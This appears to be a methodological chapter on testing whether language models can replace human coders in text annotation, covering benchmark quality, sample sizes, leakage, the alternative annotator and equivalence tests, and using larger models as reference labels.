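A better procedure is to have an adjudicator read both coders' reasons, decide by the codebook and record why. The researchers should also keep the original labels, since some disputes have no single right answer. *Whose truth is it anyway* questions the assumption that every text has one correct interpretation and that consensus among coders establishes it. This objection applies mostly to judgements such as whether a joke is offensive, and much less to questions such as whether an advert mentions working from home one day a week.

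### When the human labels are wrong

*In Validations We Trust?* (Song and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when researchers test an automated method against flawed human labels. The study used large Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly generate artificial data with known true labels, to compare evaluations of a method based on human labels with evaluations based on the true ones. The risk of reaching the wrong conclusion about the method was substantially greater when the quality of the human coding was not assured.

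Errors in a human-coded benchmark can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts belong to a category, and that a coder finds 80 of them but also wrongly includes 45 of the other 900. A model that labelled every text correctly would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 64% against that coder. Random errors in the benchmark also make models look more alike. If the benchmark is wrong on a random 10% of texts with a yes-or-no label, models that are truly 95% and 90% accurate will score about 86% and 82%.

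Low agreement between coders can be a sign of random mistakes. In a simulation by Destiny Evidence, an evidence-synthesis project, each coder had an 80% chance of labelling any record correctly. Two such coders agreed on 67% of records, with a kappa of 0.32, and only 59% of the records that the first coder marked as positive were actually positive.

Agreement between coders doesn't reveal mistakes they share. If both think "home care" means working from home, their alpha will be high even though their labels are wrong. The benchmark would then favour a small model fine-tuned on their labels over a prompted model that labelled the text correctly. Researchers can check for this by having an expert, or coders from another team, label part of the benchmark. Nakamura and colleagues compared their labels with the original annotators' on three tasks and with subject specialists' on two, and found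 no systematic evidence that they disagreed with these outsiders more than with one another.

### A recent benchmark for humanitarian interviews

Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* Several of the researchers work for Kobo, whose data-collection software for aid organisations includes AI-assisted coding, so they have an interest in the result. Their benchmark is 150 answers to a question about the unmet needs of a household in a refugee camp. The codebook has nine categories, with rules for choosing between them. For instance, if discrimination keeps someone from getting medical care, the right label is "inclusivity", not "medical treatment".

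Two experienced coders independently labelled every answer. They disagreed on eight answers (5.3%), and their alpha was 0.938. A lead researcher read their reasons and settled the disagreements. The coders also rated how relevant every other category was, so the team could later tell whether a model had picked a person's second most important need or something unrelated.

The team used the benchmark to test 46 configurations of 20 larger models, all prompted without fine-tuning. Each model labelled every answer seven times, and the team used its most frequent label. Thirty-two configurations reached an alpha of at least 0.80 with the adjudicated labels, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922. The team used Krippendorff's two limits to classify the models as reliable, tentative or unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its thinking mode, at 0.651, appears as tentative in one passage of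 the paper and unreliable in another, which suggests that models near a limit differ little.

The benchmark's weak point is its texts. Testing AI models on refugees' real interviews without their consent would have been unethical, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write the answers to detailed specifications. The team chose the mix of topics and deliberately included many indirect and mostly irrelevant answers. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can handle difficult answers, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would err on interviews from an actual camp. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the models tested. The team found no pattern in the texts that would favour it, and it scored below several competitors with an alpha of 0.853, but familiarity with its own style could still have helped it.

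The benchmark is also small for some of the conclusions. Only 19 answers concerned discrimination. The team called a model strong on these if it labelled more than 91% correctly and weak if it labelled fewer than 80% correctly, so making four mistakes instead of one was enough to move a model from strong to weak.

### How many texts?

A benchmark needs enough examples of a category to measure recall precisely. If a category makes up 2% of the corpus, 1,000 random texts contain about 20 examples. A model that finds 16 of them has a measured recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of examples grows.

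| Examples of the category | 95% interval for a measured recall of 80% | Random texts needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58–92% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 5,000 |
| 250 | 75–85% | 12,500 |

Two people would each have to label 12,500 texts to get an interval of about ten points, which few projects can manage. This is the main argument for enriching the sample, although weighting adds back some of the uncertainty, as it did with the five texts in the invented keyword example.

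Precision takes less hand-coding to measure than recall. Researchers can run the model on the whole corpus, draw 250 random texts from those it flagged and have people check them, which spares the coders from reading thousands of irrelevant texts. Nothing similar works for recall, because the texts the model missed are scattered among all those it did not flag. A project that checks only flagged texts can report excellent precision for a model that misses most of the category.

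These numbers apply to each label separately. A codebook with 19 policy areas needs enough examples of every area the study will report results for, and enough in each year or country it will compare.

### Keeping the test set clean

A benchmark is no longer a fair test once information about its labels reaches the model, a problem called contamination or leakage. This happens most often when researchers revise a prompt after reading the model's mistakes on the test texts. Fang and colleagues advise keeping the benchmark out of both prompt examples and training data. Leakage also occurs in fine-tuning when researchers use test scores to choose the number of epochs, the encoder or the probability cut-off.

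Near-duplicates are harder to notice. Newspapers reprint agency stories, employers repost adverts with a new date, and politicians tweet the same message several times. If copies land on both sides of the split, a fine-tuned model can score well by memorising them, as may have happened with Wang and Lee's prison-service answers. Researchers should remove near-duplicates before splitting the data, and should keep everything from one source, such as all the fragments of an advert, on the same side. This problem affects prompted models less, unless their prompts contain labelled examples, so it tends to favour the fine-tuned model in a comparison.

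Public datasets create the opposite bias. A larger model's original training data may have included a well-known benchmark and its labels, and outsiders can rarely check. Distillation can then pass on what the larger model memorized to a small model. New labels offer good protection, even on old texts. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, coders labelled all the texts afresh, so those labels could not have been in any model's training data, though the texts or the original studies' labels may have been. Researchers can also test a model separately on texts published after its training ended, though a lower score there may also reflect changes in language or topics.

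Locking the set means fixing its texts and labels before the final test and running that test once, on the version of the model that will label the corpus. If researchers use the errors to improve the model, those texts become development data, and the next test needs new ones. It therefore helps to draw a second random sample at the start and leave it unlabelled until needed.

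## How can one show that a model is as good as a human coder?

A model's score against a benchmark's final labels is hard to judge without knowing how well a second trained coder would score on the same texts. An accuracy of 70% is poor if that coder would reach 95%, but good if the coder would reach 65%. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that this human score varies by task, so no single pass mark works for all tasks.

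The usual method is to compare the model's rate of agreement with human coders to the coders' rate of agreement with each other. This comparison is misleading if the model and the coders are scored against different references. Suppose three coders and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of texts and make their mistakes independently.

| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
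| One coder with another coder | 82% |
| Model with one coder | 82% |
| Model with the majority label of the three coders | 88% |
| One coder with a majority label that includes that coder's own vote | 91% |

All four annotators are equally good, but a researcher who compared the model's 88% with the 82% agreement between coders would conclude that the model was better than people, and one who compared it with 91% would conclude that it was worse. In the 14 political science tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, scoring models against the coders' majority label instead of individual coders raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average.

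A model can agree with human coders more often than they agree with each other, which here is 82% of the time. A model that labelled every text correctly would agree with each coder 90% of the time.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for comparing a model with human coders. The test requires at least three human coders and a random sample of texts, usually 50 to 100.

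The researcher first leaves out one coder, say Anna. On each text, Anna's score is the share of the remaining coders who chose her label, and the model's score is the share who chose the model's label. For ratings on a scale, the score depends on the distance from the other coders' ratings. Whichever has the higher score gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Dividing each total by the number of texts gives two shares, ρ_model and ρ_Anna.

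Labels from a model are much cheaper, so Calderon and colleagues accept a small loss, ε. The model beats Anna if a one-sided t-test shows that

ρ_model > ρ_Anna − ε

The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is ρ_Anna − ρ_model, s is the standard deviation of the text-by-text differences in points, and n is the number of texts. Their rule of thumb sets ε at 0.2 if the human coders are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.

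Suppose Anna and the model tie on 80 of 100 texts, Anna is closer to the others on 11, and the model is closer on 9. Then d is 0.02 and s is 0.45. With ε at 0.15, t is −2.9 and the p-value is about 0.002, so the model counts as beating Anna although it did slightly worse. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.04.

The researcher repeats this for every coder. Several tests give several chances of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values of the m coders from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

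(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three coders, the thresholds for the p-values, ordered from smallest to largest, are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as a win, along with every smaller one. If the p-values are 0.002, 0.012 and 0.20, the model beats two of the three coders. Its winning rate is 0.67, and it passes because the rate is at least 0.5. Anna's p-value of 0.04 under the stricter ε would exceed all three thresholds.

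Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six prompted models. These are GPT-4o's results, without examples in the prompt, on the five tasks with a fixed list of labels:

| Task | Human coders | Coders' agreement with each other | GPT-4o's agreement with their majority label | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two words are related (16 types) | 8 crowd workers | 33% | 38% | 0.5 |
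| Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 66% | 68% | 0 |
| Emotional support given to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 69% | 63% | 0.75 |
| Framing of climate news | 4 trained annotators | 79% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 86% | 90% | 0.9 |

GPT-4o passed the test on word relations with an accuracy of 38% but failed it on chatbot conversations with 68%. It may still have been as good as the experts on the conversations, because each expert had judged only about 82 of them, most conversations had just two judgements, and the test counts a model as not good enough until the data show otherwise.

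### What the test takes for granted

The outcome depends heavily on ε. The four models that Calderon and colleagues examined almost always passed with ε above 0.3 and almost always failed with ε below 0.05. The rule of thumb sets the largest ε for comparisons with experts, because experts cost the most. That is reasonable for saving money, but a study whose conclusions are sensitive to small errors needs a smaller ε. The researcher should choose ε before seeing the results.

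The test also uses the other coders as the standard, so weak coders are easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to use experts where possible, publish the coders' agreement and describe who the coders were. If only one expert is available, researchers can use that person's labels as the reference and check whether the model matches them more closely than non-experts do.

Rare labels are a more serious problem for most text annotation. Suppose that 2 of 100 texts belong to a category and all the coders recognise both. A program that always answers "no" ties with Anna on 98 texts and loses on the other two. With ε at 0.1, t is −5.7, so the program passes the test without finding either text in the category. Something similar happened in one of the ten datasets, where experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark for factual consistency. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model that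 also gave mostly top marks, scored far higher than GPT-4o.

Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each text by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that rare and common labels count equally. A program that always answers "no" would then fail. But the weighted sample of 100 texts would be only about as informative as eight unweighted texts, so a good model would probably fail too. A project with a rare category therefore needs a sample with extra texts from that category.

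### Hiding a model among people

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can join a group of annotators without changing how much the group agrees. The researchers calculated alpha for a group of people, then replaced one person's labels with the model's and recalculated it, repeating this for each person and for many random resamples of the texts. The model passes their two one-sided tests only if the average change in alpha is within a small margin of zero. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same texts.

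This is a test of equivalence, whereas the alternative annotator test is one of non-inferiority. The difference matters when the model is more consistent than people. If the model finds the shared answer more reliably than a typical coder, alpha rises. If alpha rises enough, the model fails an equivalence test, even though a researcher who wants one correct label per text has no reason to penalise its consistency.

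GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) and failed on judging the truth of politicians' statements (p = 0.155). He et al. conclude that models can replace people more easily on questions of preference than on questions of knowledge. Their evidence is weak. The human raters had an alpha of only 0.20 on the films and 0.10 on the statements, so there was little agreement for a model to match. On the statements, alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model included. Random labels gave an alpha of 0.090 and a p-value of 0.092, which was closer to a pass than GPT-4o mini's. Replacing one person in a group of 43 barely changes alpha, whatever labels the replacement gives.

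The significance test is also flawed because its formula uses the number of random resamples as the sample size. If the average difference lies inside the margin, a researcher can lower the p-value by running more resamples, without collecting more labels.

Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the alternative annotator test, kept the idea of mixing human and model labels but made it a non-inferiority test. They draw three human labels per text, replace one at random with the model's, and check that alpha does not fall by more than 10% of the human disagreement. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.70, the disagreement is 0.30 and the margin is 0.03. The test also works when different people labelled different texts, as often happens with crowd workers.

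The researchers tested 18 prompted models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. They passed in 95 when each could use the best of up to five prompting methods, but this overstates their performance because the researchers picked the best method on the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed on 2 of 12.

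On one image dataset with independent correct answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2.

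Neither test has been tried on a fine-tuned model in these studies, but both need only the model's labels, so they should work with fine-tuned models too. The coders should not have labelled the training texts, or the model could match Anna's colleagues better than she does because it had trained on their labels.

### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues make the strongest recent case that capable models and careful people are interchangeable as coders. They had 13 prompted models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label the same 100 texts per task as three doctoral students, using the same codebooks. They split the 14 tasks into the seven on which the students agreed most and the seven on which the students agreed least.

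| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and the students, except Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one student when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with one student when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among the models when the students were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
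| Disagreement among the models when the students were split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". It is 0 if all the models agree, 0.5 if they split evenly, and about 0.26 if two of the 13 disagree with the other 11.

The models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed with each other on the same texts as the students did. Nakamura and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and codebooks rather than mistakes peculiar to models. They conclude that quality alone gives researchers little reason to prefer attentive human coders.

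They also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States. For each task, ten to 13 of them labelled ten texts on which the models had mostly agreed and ten on which the models had split. The workers also disagreed more on the contested texts. They matched the students' labels 65% of the time, and their alpha with the students was about 0.13 lower than the models'.

The 66% in the table is how often the models matched the majority's label on texts where the three students disagreed. With a yes-or-no label, these disagreements are always two to one. If both answers were equally defensible, the figure would be near 50%. So a typical contested text apparently leans one way, and some of the splits are probably slips by one student.

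### Should human labels have priority?

The three coders wrote the paper and were not specialists in most of the topics, so their labels are open to objection. Besides comparing these labels with those of the original annotators, they asked five political scientists with relevant doctorates to label 20 texts each on climate security or fiscal policy. The specialists agreed with each other on 93% of judgements where the models had agreed, but on only 60% where the models had disagreed. Expertise did not settle the contested cases, though this finding rests on 20 contested texts across two tasks.

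The researchers also reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, so the wording might have suited models. To address this, they repeated the exercise on three studies with detailed codebooks that other researchers had written. On economic and social policy texts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had 0.45 with each other. On nostalgia in party politics, GPT-5.5 had 0.54 with the original coders, who had 0.56 with each other.

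For political violence in Pakistan, the two models' agreement with the original labels was 0.64 and 0.67, while the students' was only 0.46. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the dataset dates from 2015 and its labels may have been in the models' training data.

A harder problem is that the students skipped the usual training so that they and the models would work from the same written rules. The evidence therefore shows that good models match graduate students who have just read a codebook, but not that they match a team that has worked with it for a month.

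Omar and colleagues' results suggest that the finding will not hold everywhere. On the Loneliness text dataset, human coders had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of the three human labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 or less. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the model's different answers when people agree that strongly.

Agreement also cannot expose an error that people and models share, such as the "home care" mistake described earlier. Cross-model disagreement can miss these errors too, since models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake. Nakamura and colleagues answer that researchers can rarely observe the truth about a concept such as "moral rhetoric", and that validity has to be built up from several kinds of indirect evidence. This describes the problem fairly but gives no protection against a shared mistake.

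Their conclusion holds in a narrower form. When a capable model and a single coder disagree about a contested text, the researcher shouldn't assume that the model is wrong. But when several trained people agree on a label and the model disagrees, their label should take priority until someone reads the text and finds a reason to overrule it.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending people the texts on which models disagree, and rewriting the codebook until clearer rules no longer help. Some texts will stay ambiguous. For these they calculate a range instead of forcing a label. If A is 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 otherwise, and Ŷ is the label of a clear text, the share of positive texts lies between

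(1/N) Σ (1 − A) Ŷ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − A) Ŷ + A]

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "no" and the upper bound counts every one as "yes". If 1,500 of 10,000 texts are clearly positive and 800 are ambiguous, the share of positive texts is between 15% and 23%.

Nobody can check 10,000 texts for ambiguity, so the researchers use disagreement among models as a first guess, Â, and correct it with a random sample that people review:

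Ã = Â + (S / π) (A − Â)

S is 1 for a reviewed text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of review. Suppose the models' disagreement marks 8% of both the corpus and the reviewed sample as ambiguous. If people find that 12% of the sample is ambiguous, the correction raises the estimate for the corpus from 8% to 12%.

They applied the bounds to 4,525 passages about climate change from speeches at the United Nations, to see which states describe it as a security threat. They reviewed 200 random passages and judged 24 to be ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change a grave threat to human survival but did not mention the Security Council, and the original study's definition could be read to include or exclude this. An ordinary regression on the models' labels gave fairly precise estimates for the Security Council's permanent members and for small island states. Under the bounds,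 different defensible readings of the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimate.

The bounds are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that every ambiguous passage is coded in whichever way moves the estimate furthest, which is unlikely if ambiguity has little to do with which state is speaking. They also depend on judgements about which passages are ambiguous, and one of the three researchers made the final decision on the disputed ones. The method is most useful for checking that a result doesn't depend on how anyone settled the borderline cases.

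### When people really do read a text differently

So far, disagreement has been something to reduce or work around, but researchers may want to measure it when the question is, for example, whether a joke is offensive. Majority labels then hide part of the answer. If 40% of people find each of 100 jokes offensive, all 100 will be labeled as not offensive.

A model can also pass a replacement test while misrepresenting a minority. Omar and colleagues tested models on conversations rated for safety by people from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed when the researchers pooled everyone's ratings, but only the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A failure in one group can also mean that the group supplied too little data for a clear result. When the raters' groups are unknown, Omar and colleagues suggest an equivalence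 test, which a model fails if it makes the ratings much more uniform than people's.

A fine-tuned model can learn the spread directly. In the usual cross-entropy loss, the target is the one label that the coders settled on. The alternative is to use the share of coders who chose each label:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_c q_ic log p(c | x_i)

Here q_ic is the share of coders who gave text i the label c, and p is the model's probability for that label. If three of five coders call a joke offensive, the loss for that joke is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 1.85. If every text has the same number of coders, keeping each coder's label as a separate training example has the same effect.

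The same formula can score a finished model on test texts if the model gives a probability for every label, as encoders do. Running a prompted model repeatedly is an unreliable substitute. When Nakamura and colleagues ran models ten times per text, GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer on 41% of the texts the students disagreed on and 11% of the others. Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer on about 2% of the texts in each group.

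Learning the spread of coders' labels also has drawbacks. With three coders, the share who apply a label can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and a careless coder shifts it just as a sincere minority reader does. A project therefore needs more coders per text and still has to check that they read carefully. The downstream estimate also changes meaning, because averaging the model's probabilities estimates how often a person like the coders would apply the label. The result therefore depends on whom the project recruited.

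## Can a larger model replace human coders as the reference?

The tests in the last two sections all use human labels, but some of the largest annotation projects have hardly any. These projects instead compare the small model with a larger one and treat the larger model's labels as the reference (the answers counted as correct).

The choice between human coders and a larger model usually depends more on the size of the codebook than on the size of the corpus, because a benchmark doesn't have to grow with the corpus. One project described below answers 18 questions about each text in 57 languages. A benchmark with only 100 texts per language, each read by two people, would take about 205,000 human judgements, from coders who between them read all 57 languages. A larger model can produce that many labels in a day. The projects described below also need less evidence that their labels are accurate,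 because they sort web pages to help AI developers choose training data, and a wrong label usually means only that a poor page gets in or a good one is lost. A researcher who wants to publish the share of pages in a category needs better evidence.

### Two web-scale projects

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, labelled 23.6 billion web pages in 12 categories, including subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. Their annotator was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The references were two larger models from other companies, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which labelled 2,017 random pages and 871 science and technology pages. An annotator could give a page up to two labels in a category, and two annotators counted as agreeing if they shared a label. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa with the two reference models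 on the random pages.

| Category | 32B teacher | 0.5B student |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, broadest level | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Extraction artifacts | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The average hides the student's failure on "extraction artifacts", which records whether a page's text contains leftovers such as menus or broken formulas. The student's kappa there is about a third of the teacher's. Hojel and colleagues rightly point out that kappa exaggerates such changes when a few labels dominate, but the student's raw disagreement with the references also tripled, from 7% to 21%.

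On reasoning depth and technical correctness, the student agreed with the references more than its teacher did. It may have averaged out some of the teacher's noise. It may also have learned to give the most common answers more often, since the agreement expected by chance on reasoning depth rose from 69% to 89%. Human labels could show which explanation is right.

To justify using models as the reference, Hojel and colleagues had six people, in two groups of three, label 1,150 pages in four categories. Kappa between two people in the same group ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Kappa between a person and either large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3, ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, and each person agreed more with both models than with anyone else in their group.

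More accurate models would produce this pattern, as in the last section's example of a model that labels every text correctly. But people who agree with each other this little may need a clearer codebook or more training. The experiment also left out GPT-4o, one of the two reference models, and the two categories on which the student did worst.

One check did compare the student with human judgement. People vetted 42 mathematics websites and 30 programming websites as at least 90% on topic. The student labelled 97.6% of 12,835 pages from the mathematics sites as mathematics, but only 0.52% of all pages. This is good evidence that it can identify mathematics, though pages from specialist sites are probably easier to label than a proof on a personal blog. It is not evidence that the student can judge reasoning depth or technical correctness.

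Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro as their single reference model in *propella-1*. They trained Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from several larger models, then used the 4B model to annotate just over three billion documents for 18 properties, such as educational value, commercial bias and the presence of personal information. On 3,000 test documents, they compared the small models with Gemini 3 Pro, using an average of three agreement measures on which 1 is perfect. The 4B model scored 0.779 and the 0.6B model 0.729. The 4B model also agreed more closely with Gemini 3 Pro than Gemini 3 Flash did, although Flash had the full rubric of about 8,000 words in its prompt and the small model had only a summary.

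People labelled none of the test set and only a small part of the training data, mostly texts that hosted models had refused to process. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the small models and the reference may share errors that only human labels would reveal. They also say that the test set, which averages about 53 documents per language, may be too small to detect differences between languages. They still use the labels to draw conclusions about the corpora, reporting, for example, that 21.4% of German PDF documents are of "excellent" quality, against 2.4% of German pages in a large web collection. Those figures depend on what a small model learned to call excellent from larger ones, and human readers may judge quality differently.

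### Keeping only the texts on which models agree

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tried to make model-generated reference labels more reliable by requiring three models to agree. The benchmark, ContentBench, has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes a post only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label: genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral query or procedural statement. Haman alone then checked all 1,000 labels. Half of the posts are balanced across the five labels, and the other half are sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread.

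In September 2025, Haman prompted 59 low-cost models, none fine-tuned for the task. The ten best agreed with the reference 97.2% to 99.8% of the time and could label 50,000 posts for $1 to $5. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary computer, agreed on 76% of the posts in the balanced half and only 4% of the hard sarcasm. Sarcasm makes up a fifth of the balanced half, so a model could miss nearly all of it and still reach 76%. One sarcastic post congratulated a study on a robust finding that held in every analysis, provided that one participant stayed in the sample. Forty-seven of the 59 models treated it as genuine praise.

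Requiring unanimous labels removes many of the difficult texts, because good judges tend to disagree on them. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 texts are clear and 200 are hard. Three models assign yes-or-no labels, make mistakes independently, and are each right on 98% of the clear texts and 70% of the hard ones. They agree unanimously on about 753 clear texts and only 74 hard ones, so the share of hard texts falls from 20% to 9%. A fourth model that is right on 99% of the clear texts and 65% of the hard ones would score 92% on the full set and about 96% on the reduced one.

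In ContentBench, the unanimity rule removed few posts from the balanced half, since the three models agreed on 500 of 518 candidates. Most of the selection happened earlier, because the writing models had instructions to produce posts that made a single point and that a human reader would find easy to interpret. Real posts, however, are often half serious or make two points.

Haman says the results apply only to clearly classifiable cases and sees this as an advantage. When the right label is clear, a disagreement is probably the tested model's mistake. ContentBench is therefore good at exposing weak models, but a score of 99% on it is a poor predictor of performance on a real corpus. The study also doesn't show whether fine-tuning would teach a 3-billion-parameter model to recognise sarcasm.

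### What agreement with a teacher can show

Suppose a student and its teacher label 1,000 texts "yes" or "no". They agree on 95% of them, and the teacher is right on 85%. The student's accuracy then depends on how many of the 50 disagreements are on texts the teacher labeled incorrectly.

| Where the student disagrees | Right where the teacher is right (850 texts) | Right where the teacher is wrong (150 texts) | Student's accuracy |
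|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the teacher is right | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| At random | about 807 | about 8 | 81.5% |
| Only where the teacher is wrong | 850 | 50 | 90% |

In general, if a is the agreement, t is the teacher's accuracy and the two add up to at least 1, the student's accuracy lies between

a + t − 1 and 1 − |a − t|

The same limits hold for codebooks with more than two labels, but the upper limit is harder to reach, because a student that disagrees with a teacher's wrong label may choose another wrong label. Both limits also hold when the reference is some other model, as in the two web-scale projects.

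If a student model agrees with its teacher on 95% of texts, its accuracy can differ from the teacher's by at most five points. But agreement doesn't measure the teacher's own accuracy. If the teacher were right only 60% of the time, the student would be right between 55% and 65% of the time. A student that copied GPT-4 perfectly in Pangakis and Wolken's tasks would typically have been wrong about half of the texts it flagged. Agreement, like accuracy, is a poor guide when a category is rare.

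A project that has human labels for measuring the teacher can usually score the student on them directly, which is better than calculating a range. The range is mainly useful when someone else has already tested the teacher on similar texts, and even then, the teacher's accuracy on one codebook is weak evidence about its accuracy on another.

### What happened when people checked

Celikik and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the explanations that their grammar annotators write for learners. It accepted 99.06% of GPT-5.4's explanations, 94.91% of those from the fine-tuned 4B model and 93.88% of those from the 0.8B model. A person then judged every explanation by the same rubric, and a second person resolved the discrepancies. The final acceptance rate was about 95% for all three systems, with no significant difference between them.

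The gap of four to five points came from the judge, GPT-5.5. It rejected fewer than 1% of GPT-5.4's explanations, while people rejected about 5%, so it must have accepted at least about four in five of the explanations that people rejected. Celikik and colleagues conclude that it favoured a closely related model. Whatever the cause, without the human review Preply would have believed that its cheap model wrote worse explanations than the expensive one. GPT-5.5's labels also made the small model look worse in the span test described earlier.

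*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-5 when it compared automatic rankings of feedback on mathematics mistakes with the judgements of ten students and professors. GPT-5 was a modestly worse reference than LoMTL, another automatic evaluator. Its rankings had an average kappa of 0.44 with the human judgements, compared with 0.52 for LoMTL's.

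In *Fine-tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers*, Huang, Schussheim and colleagues (2026) trained Phi-3.5 Mini at Microsoft to rate from 0 to 4 how well a company document answers an employee's search. Privacy rules often prevent people from reading real searches, so GPT-4o wrote the training queries and rated the results. The researchers then tested both models on 923 query-document pairs, covering 228 queries, that trained annotators had rated, and found that Phi-3.5 Mini was as good as GPT-4o.

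Given two documents for the same query, GPT-4o put them in the same order as the annotators for 62.6% of pairs, counting ties. The student did so for 63.8% and Phi-3.5 Mini without fine-tuning for 42.2%. The student also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, 0.953 to 0.944, on a measure that rewards ranking the most relevant documents first, and it cost about a nineteenth as much per token.

The student's lead over GPT-4o depends too much on the training data to count as a win. Huang and colleagues trained five versions on the invented queries, varying the amount and kind of data, and their pairwise scores ranged from 61.0% to 63.8%. Three beat GPT-4o and two did not. The human labels were also valuable because Huang and colleagues could score GPT-4o against them. Both models ordered more than a third of the pairs differently from the annotators, and comparing the models only with each other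 could not have revealed that.

### The case for a model reference

Human labels also have faults. Coders tire and may read a rule differently in the second week than in the first, whereas a larger model can apply the same 8,000-word rubric to the last document as to the first. In the Essential-Web experiment, people agreed so little with one another that any one of them would have made a poor reference. Model labels are also cheap enough for a test set to include hundreds of examples of a rare label, and can cover languages for which a project has no coder.

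These advantages count most when comparing a small model with a larger one. Without any human labelling, Hojel and colleagues found that their student model failed on extraction artifacts. A project can use the same method to choose between several students or to check that a compressed version still gives the original's answers. For these uses, the reference only has to be stable. Its errors matter much more when the researcher wants to know whether the labels are true, because the student and the reference may make the same mistakes.

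### Testing the reference on human work first

A project can keep most of these advantages if it first has the larger model redo work that people have already done. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues did this in November 2026 with car adverts from Autotrader UK (*Auto-Features*, 2026). Each advert came with a list of about 150 features that the exact car could have. Annotators marked every mention of a feature in the text, then linked each one to the matching entries on the list. More than 40 students marked mentions, and the final human-labelled set covers 430 adverts.

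Ventirozos and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash redo 1,301 of the students' linking decisions, using the same shortlists of about 16 options, before giving it any new work. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and the students, compared with 0.64 between two students. These figures come from different samples, since two students had linked the same item in only 108 cases, so the researchers claim only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator. They had also developed the prompt on those 1,301 items, which could have inflated the model's kappa, but it was about the same (0.69) on the full set of 5,440.

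The exercise also showed that the model was least trustworthy on items that students had linked to several features. It matched the student's answer exactly on 82% of items linked to no features, 74% of those linked to one, 34% of those linked to two or three, and 14% of those linked to four or more. The researchers read those disagreements and found that most came from students who had linked too many features or the wrong ones.

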